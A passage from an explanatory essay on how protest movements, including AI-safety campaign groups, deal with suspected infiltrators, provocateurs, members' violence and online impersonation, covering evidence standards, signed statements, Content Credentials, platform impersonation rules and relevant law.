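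That article's author, the veteran organiser George Lakey, gives an example of what can happen to a group that hides its nonviolence. Some white supporters of the Black liberation movement in Philadelphia used only nonviolent tactics but did not publicise this, because they feared it would look disloyal to the armed Black Panthers. Police broke into an apartment where some of the leaders lived, allegedly put dynamite in the refrigerator, and then "found" it. The raid almost destroyed the group. Lakey thinks openness would have protected it. This is plausible but impossible to check, and he reports the planting only as an allegation.

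Ben Case, a researcher who defends mixed tactics, thinks advocates of strict nonviolence misread their best evidence. A well-known study by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns to overthrow governments succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Case points out in Convergence's *Magic Numbers Are No Shortcut to Strategy* that the study classified campaigns by their main method. Nearly all the "primarily nonviolent" campaigns included riots, sabotage or fights with police. In Serbia in 2000, for example, protesters drove a bulldozer through police lines and set fire to the parliament building.

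Case is right that this study doesn't show that a broken window dooms a movement. But it gives little support for breaking windows either, because the campaigns it covers were trying to bring down governments. Wasow's findings on riots and elections are more relevant to a group that wants a new law, and they suggest that violence can hurt the group's cause.

Case also objects that demands for strict nonviolence split movements into "good" and "bad" protesters and help the authorities, who will call protesters violent whatever they do. In an earlier article, reposted by Films For Action, he accused advocates of strategic nonviolence of abandoning and even incriminating activists who damage property. A conduct rule can avoid much of this because it applies only to a group's own members and events. The group does not have to denounce everyone else, and it can choose to call the police only when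 people are in danger. Case himself accepts the need for discipline within each action.

### Public accusations and strong proof

If the imaginary movement publicly accused everyone who urged lawbreaking, it would name about 20 sincere members and 3 infiltrators. Sterling warns that a group that wrongly accuses someone loses that person's skills and suffers lasting divisions. The person can also sue for defamation. In England the accuser generally has to prove the accusation was true, and even a group that wins may face large legal bills.

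In the worst cases, suspicion has led to killings. In 1969, Black Panthers in New Haven tortured and murdered Alex Rackley, a young member, because they thought he was an informer. In 1975, members of the American Indian Movement killed Anna Mae Aquash, an activist whom some of them suspected of informing. No good evidence has emerged that either was an informer.

Someone who accuses a member of being an infiltrator may be helping the movement's opponents, as happened when COINTELPRO falsely labelled genuine members as informants (snitch-jacketing). A real infiltrator can start a false rumour to get rid of a rival or divert attention.

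Sterling advises anyone who feels certain that someone is an infiltrator to talk privately to a few trusted people first. At Standing Rock, the 2016–17 protest camp against an oil pipeline in North Dakota, she and others made this a light-hearted game. Each person described one worrying incident, and the rest said whether they had noticed it and whether it seemed serious or an ordinary human failing. The game can calm people down, but friends who already share a suspicion may reinforce it.

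Documents can provide much better evidence. When Lakey was running a Quaker antiwar group in Philadelphia, he found an envelope on his desk with no return address. It contained photocopied FBI documents showing that one of his staff had been reporting the group's plans. A genuine file of that kind is thousands of times more likely to describe an informant than a sincere member, enough to outweigh the starting odds of 1 to 99. But the FBI also forged letters, so a group should first check whether the documents are genuine. It can look for details that only someone at the meetings could have known, and ask whether a lawyer, a journalist or the agency itself can confirm the documents.

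If the documents turn out to be reliable, the group should cut off the person's access to accounts and offices before confronting them because, as Sterling warns, an exposed infiltrator may try to do as much damage as possible before leaving. The group should then privately tell the people who were closest to the infiltrator. Any public statement should claim only what the documents prove, so a payment record would support a claim that the person was an informer but not that they incited anyone.

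Many investigations never reach that standard. The Undercover Research Group's *Was My Friend a Spycop*, a free guide for activists, includes advice on inconclusive cases and on how friends can support each other through them.

Even when a group is sure who the infiltrator is, it is sometimes better not to expose him. In the early 2000s ACT UP members identified an infiltrator, according to one of them, and agreed to carry on without letting him know because they thought they would not recognise his replacement. This can work with someone who only listens, but not with a provocateur or with an officer who is deceiving a member in a sexual relationship.

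### When a movement blames provocateurs for its own violence

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame infiltrators for violence that a movement's real supporters committed. After supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, some of his allies said the FBI had instigated the attack. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds no proof of undercover FBI agents at Jan. 6 attack* (2024) cites a 2023 poll in which a quarter of Americans thought this was definitely or probably true.

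The Justice Department's inspector general found no evidence of undercover FBI employees in the crowds on January 6. The FBI did have 26 informants in Washington that day, three of whom it had asked to be there, according to Axios' *FBI had no undercover agents at Jan. 6 riot, report finds* (2024). Four of the 26 entered the Capitol and another 13 went into restricted areas around it, but the FBI had not authorised any of them to do so or to encourage crimes.

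Trump then cited the informants as evidence for the theory. He told reporters that "24 or 28 people came now from the FBI", according to Just Security's *Unpacking the Inspector General Report on January 6th*. The presence of informants is level one on the five-level scale, while the claim that the FBI instigated the attack is level five. The presence of 26 informants could not explain what most of the thousands of participants did.

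The theory also harmed one of Trump's own supporters. Ray Epps, a former Marine, had joined the crowd and later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Fox News host Tucker Carlson repeatedly suggested that he was a government agent, and Epps said harassment forced him and his wife to sell their Arizona ranch and move (Fortune, 2024). He sued Fox for defamation, but a judge dismissed the case twice, the second time finding that he had not shown that Fox knew its statements were false (First Amendment Watch). American courts generally require such proof only from people they regard as public figures, so an ordinary activist who sued over a false accusation might have an easier case.

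The calculation about the 1,000 members applies here too. If someone throws a bottle at a march and nothing else is known about them, they are probably a sincere protester. The movement should therefore condemn the act first and say that it does not know who did it. If evidence of a provocateur emerges later, the movement can publish it but should still admit that any members who joined in chose to do so.

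### Vetting, cells, open meetings and marshals

Groups can also try to make infiltration harder or less damaging before anyone comes under suspicion.

| Method | What it helps prevent | What it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting newcomers | Strangers getting quick access to money, keys or members' data | Officers with prepared identities; members who start informing later | Delay; puts off newcomers, including people with good reasons for privacy |
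| Closed cells | Leaks of plans | A provocateur inside the cell | Fewer recruits; the group looks conspiratorial |
| Open meetings | Incitement without witnesses; rumours of secret plots | Informants, who can simply walk in | Opponents learn the plans; anyone can disrupt a meeting |
| Trained marshals | One person's violence spreading through a march | Crimes committed elsewhere | Training time; marshals can misjudge people |

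Vetting and cells are part of what activists call *security culture*, a set of shared habits that protect a group from surveillance. According to *What Is Security Culture*, by the anarchist collective CrimethInc., the central principle is that nobody should know sensitive information they don't need. If everyone follows it, members can work with strangers without worrying about who might be an informer, which is an advantage over hunting for infiltrators.

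Closed cells offer little protection against provocateurs and may even help them. Eric McDavid and his two friends discussed sabotage in private with the FBI's informant, so nobody outside the group could object. At an open meeting, someone who proposes a bombing must do so in front of dozens of people who may object.

Secrecy also makes it harder for a movement to grow. In *Violence, nonviolence, security and transparency* (2026), the nonviolence writer Tom Hastings argues that activists guard their plans so closely that they ignore, rebuff or alienate possible recruits. He gives no figures, but the activists whom Starr and colleagues interviewed described similar problems.

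Thomas-Hébert's study offers some evidence that openness can work. She spent 24 months with New York protest groups between 2016 and 2019, interviewed 40 activists and lawyers, and used oral histories from ACT UP. The groups held open meetings and assumed the police were listening. At the start, someone would announce that any police officer present was legally required to say so. None ever did, and members booed and joked about it, which seems to have eased their fear. When planning to get arrested for civil disobedience, though, they met in smaller groups and removed the details from the minutes.

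She concludes that a public commitment to nonviolence protected these groups from provocateurs and helped them survive surveillance. The study cannot show how many provocateurs this commitment deterred, and she acknowledges that she could interview only people who had stayed. The groups were also mostly white and middle-class, in a city where a legal settlement restricts police spying on political groups. At a Black Lives Matter protest, one of her interviewees offered water to an organiser with a headache, who would accept it only from people she knew. The interviewee found this paranoid, but police emails showed that undercover officers and informants had infiltrated the movement's marches in the city a few years earlier.

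Marshals are useful whether or not a group is open. Lakey's Quaker group always had trained peacekeepers with armbands at its demonstrations, and he credits them with preventing trouble even though an informant had been passing the group's plans to the FBI. The peacekeepers did not need to know who the informant was, because they could step in and calm people down no matter who started a fight.

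## Showing who speaks for a movement

When a reporter asks after an attack whether the attacker belonged to a movement, often nobody can answer for the whole movement. In February 2011 an open letter in the name of Anonymous, a loose collective of online activists, threatened the websites of the Westboro Baptist Church, a small Kansas congregation known for picketing funerals. A second statement in the name of Anonymous called the letter a hoax and suggested that the church had written it. Anyone could post as Anonymous, so neither author had more authority than the other.

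An organisation within a movement can show who speaks for it more easily than the whole movement can, because it can know who its members and spokespeople are. But it can disown someone only on its own behalf. PauseAI, for example, can say that a man was never one of its volunteers, but it has no authority to say that he was not part of the AI safety movement.

### Four levels of affiliation

People often confuse four different claims about someone's connection to an organisation.

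| Claim | What would establish it | What the organisation has to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| He shares its concern | His own words | Nothing he did, though critics may question its public warnings |
| He uses its forum | The forum's records | How it moderated him |
| He belongs to it | A membership record, or work he did under an organiser's direction | How it chose and supervised him |
| He speaks for it | A title or written permission | His public statements, until it withdraws his authority |

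On the available evidence, Daniel Moreno-Gama reached the second level with PauseAI. Commentators who called him a "PauseAI activist" placed him at the third. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that the server where he posted was global and separate from the channels her organisation uses to organise. Sam Kirchner had been at the fourth level as a co-founder of Stop AI, so the group could only announce that his role was over.

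Belonging is the hardest level to define, because volunteers come and go. Someone who came to two meetings and handed out leaflets might or might not count. A group should settle this in advance, because a definition written the day after an attack will look self-serving. It could, for example, count only people who have signed its code of conduct and whom a named organiser has accepted.

Membership records can also endanger the people in them. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the names of the NAACP's members in the state. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the NAACP did not have to hand them over, after hearing that members whose names became known had lost jobs and faced threats. A group should therefore publish the names of its spokespeople but keep its membership list private, with one or two trusted people able to check whether a particular person is on it.

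### Registers and badges

A register is a public page on the organisation's website that lists its spokespeople, chapters and social media accounts. A reporter can look up an unfamiliar account there in a minute. Each listed account should link back to the page. Former spokespeople and closed accounts should stay listed, with dates, since a group that deletes a name after an attack will seem to be hiding something.

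But readers have to start from the real website. In December 2004 BBC World wanted to interview someone from Dow Chemical about the Bhopal disaster and found a website that looked like Dow's. It belonged to the Yes Men, a pair of activist pranksters, one of whom went on air as a Dow spokesman and promised $12 billion for the victims. Dow's share price fell before the BBC corrected the story. A call to a number Dow had published elsewhere would probably have exposed the hoax.

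Some social networks let an organisation link its accounts to its website. On Bluesky (2025), an account can use a web domain as its username once the owner proves control of the domain, and more than 270,000 accounts had done so by April 2025. As the blog post *verification on bluesky is already perfect* (2024) points out, this shows that the account and the website have the same owner, but it can't stop anyone from opening an impostor account under an ordinary username. Bluesky also lets selected organisations verify other accounts, as *The New York Times* does for its journalists. A national campaign with that status could verify its chapters.

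Verification badges are often weaker evidence than they look. Twitter's blue checkmark used to mean that the company had confirmed who someone was. *Renting credibility* (Samyn and Rossetti, 2026) explains that X gives a checkmark that looks the same to anyone who buys a subscription.

Meta introduced a free "Facebook Verified" badge in July 2026, based on a video selfie. According to Babbs and Stewardson's *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge* (2026), Meta seems to compare two images that the user supplies, without independent proof of identity, and has stated no limit on how many accounts one face can verify. Pages, the accounts that organisations use, cannot get the badge, according to PPC Land's *Meta's free Facebook badge blocks pages, promode and under 18 accounts*. The badge therefore shows that someone completed a face check, but does not show whom that person represents. Meta also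 sells a badge that requires an identity check and includes monitoring for impostors.

In October 2026, X expanded a test that requires flagged accounts to prove that a real person runs them, as MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) reported. The test may catch automated accounts, but a contractor's employee who poses as an extremist and writes the posts by hand would pass.

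### Signed statements

A digital signature lets readers check who issued a statement and whether anyone has altered it. The organisation's software creates two matching keys, both very large numbers. The organisation publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. To sign a statement, the software reduces the text to a number called a hash, which changes if someone moves a single comma. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. A reader's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text.

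RSA, a common signing method, can be shown with small numbers. The private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides know the number 33. If the hash is 4, the organisation raises 4 to the seventh power to get 16,384, then divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The reader raises 16 to the third power to get 4,096, then divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. A forger could work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 times 11, which is why real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

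Readers also need to know that the public key is genuine, so allied groups should publish copies of it. A thief or rogue employee who has the private key can sign anything.

A valid signature is strong evidence that someone with the private key issued the statement, but a missing signature does not prove forgery. A group that signs only a third of its statements leaves most of its genuine ones unsigned. Reporters also know that a group could use a missing signature to disown a real post it regrets.

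### Content Credentials

The C2PA standard applies the same idea to pictures and video. It attaches a signed record, called Content Credentials, which can state what camera or AI system made the file, when, and whether anyone edited it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical study of the standard, notes that its designers make only two security claims, that software can detect tampering with the record and that it can detect changes to certain parts of the file.

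The person who signs a provenance record can lie in it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a record claiming human authorship can be valid even if an AI model made the image. An attacker can also strip a file's record and attach a new one with different claims. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that validated provenance does not prove that content is true.

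Content Credentials are most useful to a campaign group when someone edits one of its videos. If an opponent splices a threat into a recorded speech, the group can produce the signed original. The doctored copy will probably have no credentials, but that is little evidence of tampering because hardly any images have them. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, from a standards body for the news industry, found them on 15 of 6,845 images it sampled in mid-2026, or 0.22 percent.

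Social networks also make poor use of the information. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put up 516 posts over three weeks and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-generated content. Its second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that most had improved. Official use is only beginning. The British government was still running a trial on its own material in October 2026, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*.

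The records can also expose people who need to stay anonymous. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a filmmaker wants to leak footage of corporate wrongdoing. Her editing software asked for her name and email address during setup, and the credentials it adds to the footage might identify her. A group should therefore attach credentials to its official videos but check volunteers' footage for personal details before sharing it.

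### Someone who answers the phone

Most reporters on deadline will make a call, though few will check a signature, so an organisation needs a published number that someone answers within the hour, including at weekends. That person needs access to the register and the membership records, and permission to say "we don't know yet". PauseAI gave reporters a press address at the end of its statement on the Altman attack. Reporters should take the contact details from the group's own website, since a forger can put a false number on a fake press release.

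| Tool | False claims it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Invented spokespeople, chapters and accounts | Copies of the website; listed accounts that someone has hacked |
| Username tied to a domain | An account that claims to be the official one | Accounts that pose as ordinary supporters |
| Paid or selfie badge | Some automated accounts | Anyone willing to pay or show a face |
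| Signed statement | Altered copies of a signed text | Unsigned forgeries; misuse of the key |
| Content Credentials | Altered copies of a signed picture or video | Files without credentials; lies by the signer |
| Press contact | Forgeries that a reporter asks about | Screenshots that spread without a reporter |

None of these tools would have exposed "Jonathan Doomer", because the account did not claim to speak for any organisation.

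### A violent post in a group's name

Suppose an X account called "Slower AI Ohio" posts a photograph of a company's office in Columbus at nine on a Saturday evening and says the office will burn on Monday. A state legislator shares a screenshot. Slower AI, an imaginary campaign group, has never heard of the account.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** A volunteer saves the post's address, the username, the time and time zone, the profile page and the most prominent shares. Screenshots are easy to fake, so she also saves a copy with an independent web archive. Nobody contacts the account or deletes anything from the group's own forum.
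2. **Warn people in danger.** The post names a building and a day, so the press officer calls the police and the company at once, before anyone knows who wrote it. American police can require a platform to keep an account's data for 90 days while they seek a court order. The volunteer reports the post to X twice, as a threat and as impersonation.
3. **Check the records.** Someone looks through the register, including closed accounts, and asks organisers in Ohio whether they recognise the name. They also check whether anyone has lost control of an official account.
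4. **Publish what is known and unknown.** By ten o'clock the group posts a short statement: "An account using our name has threatened an office in Columbus. It is not on our list of official accounts, and we do not yet know who runs it. We condemn the threat and have told the police. We will post an update at 9 a.m." The statement leaves out the photograph, which would only give the threat a larger audience.
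5. **Correct the statement.** On Tuesday an old email shows that a former volunteer opened the account in 2024 for a chapter that never met. The group adds this to the top of the original statement, with the date, and sends it to every reporter who received the first version.

The group only had to add to its statement. If it had said on Saturday that opponents had staged the threat, it would now have to withdraw a false accusation. The records still don't show who wrote the post, since the volunteer may have sold the account or lost the password.

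In October 2018 someone mailed pipe bombs to prominent critics of Donald Trump. While packages were still turning up, several conservative commentators suggested that Democrats had staged the attacks to win sympathy before the midterm elections. On 26 October police arrested Cesar Sayoc, a Trump supporter whose van was covered in pictures of Trump and attacks on his opponents. He pleaded guilty and got twenty years in prison.

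A movement that makes this mistake will find it harder to persuade reporters when it does have proof of a forgery, though nobody seems to have measured how much harder. A false accusation can also make supporters less watchful while the real attacker is still free, and the people it names may sue. Waiting is also risky, because a smear can keep some of its effect after a correction. The group can reduce that risk by immediately publishing the facts it has checked, such as that the account is not in its register.

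### Funding and similar names

Campaigners who hide their funding look like a front group even when they are honest. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, Goldman reported, and the institute's open letter of March 2023 inspired PauseAI's name. If PauseAI had tried to hide either fact, a critic could present it as a discovery.

A useful disclosure lists each large donor, with the amount, date and any conditions, as well as the creators the group pays and the decisions donors can influence. Disclosure protects the group against the charge of secrecy, but it does not prove that the group is independent, because a donor can shape a group's priorities without giving orders. It also may not change many minds, as the climate experiment by Cho and colleagues suggested.

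Disclosure can also expose donors to harassment. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to report their major donors' names to the state, partly because the rule could deter people from donating. A group can reduce this risk by naming only large donors and publishing totals for the rest.

Similar names also cause confusion. PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI are separate organisations, but all three had to answer questions after one man's attack. Such groups can sign a short agreement on who may use which name and logo, who answers the press about each group, and how quickly they will tell each other about an expulsion or a threat. A parent organisation can license its name to chapters on condition that they follow its rules, and withdraw the licence if they don't.

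American courts will sometimes enforce a political group's right to its name. In 1997 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a New York group from using the name of United We Stand America, an organisation that grew out of Ross Perot's 1992 presidential campaign. But trademark law does not give anyone ownership of a cause, and an agreement does not bind groups that never signed it.

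### Platform rules and the law in late 2026

The big social networks all ban impersonation. X's *Authenticity* (2025) forbids users to deceive others by impersonating people, groups or organisations, or by using invented identities. A parody account must carry X's parody label, use a different picture from its target's, and include a word such as "parody" at the start of its name and in its description. X can order changes to a profile or suspend the account. X also allows an organisation's chapters to run separate accounts.

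Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* bans speaking as a person or organisation without permission. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* covers copied branding and AI imitations of someone's voice or likeness.

Reporting an account takes little effort and sometimes works quickly. Twitter suspended the false "antifa" account within a day, but by then the president's son had shared its post elsewhere.

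The European Union's Digital Services Act does not require platforms to verify users, but it bars them from falsely suggesting that they have done so, according to *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) by UKE, Poland's telecoms regulator. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because its paid checkmark deceived users and exposed them to impersonation fraud. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

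The case may help investigators more than it helps impersonated groups. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X agreed in July to improve its public archive of advertisements and give eligible researchers free access to public data. A board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X proposed to audit the changes.

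Britain's Online Safety Act requires the largest platforms to let users verify their identity, and to let adults filter out people who haven't. Ofcom, the regulator, consulted until 2 October on what counts as verification. Babbs and Stewardson argue Ofcom's draft is so flexible that Facebook's selfie badge might satisfy much of it.

A US rule that took effect in April 2024 bans impersonating businesses, including nonprofits, in commerce. But the FTC, the consumer protection agency that wrote the rule, said it does not cover impersonation "in connection with political or other non-commercial speech". The rule could therefore apply to a forged fundraising appeal but would not apply to a forged call for violence. In the rule's first year, the FTC brought five cases and got 13 websites taken down, all of which had impersonated the FTC itself.

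Private lawsuits have similar limits. In December 2010 anonymous activists issued a fake press release in which Koch Industries promised to stop funding groups that deny climate change. The company sued for trademark infringement, among other claims, and subpoenaed web firms to identify the activists. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2011, partly because the hoax was not commercial, and barred Koch from using the identifying information it had obtained. A campaign group that sued the author of a forged manifesto could lose for the same reason. California makes it a crime to convincingly impersonate a real person online to harm, threaten or defraud someone, but the law doesn't cover invented people.

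Defamation law protects identifiable people and organisations, so calling "AI doomers" terrorists usually defames no one. If the accuser is anonymous, many American courts follow a 2001 New Jersey decision and require evidence of a real claim before ordering a platform to identify them. A lawsuit can take years and forces the claimant to hand over documents. Even so, a specific false accusation against a named campaigner makes the strongest case, and a lawyer's letter may be enough to get a correction.

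Records requests have revealed more about covert operations than defamation suits have. Carl Stern's request and lawsuit forced the release of COINTELPRO documents, and public records revealed the AI personas that police were buying from Massive Blue. American freedom of information laws apply to public bodies, so requesters can use them to get records about a private firm only if it deals with government.

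British data protection law also lets people ask a private organisation for the information it holds on them. In 2009 the UK's data protection regulator seized a secret blacklist that construction companies had used to vet workers. It named more than 3,000 people, many of them trade unionists, who could then obtain their own files. Hundreds of them sued, and in 2016 the companies apologised and paid tens of millions of pounds to settle.
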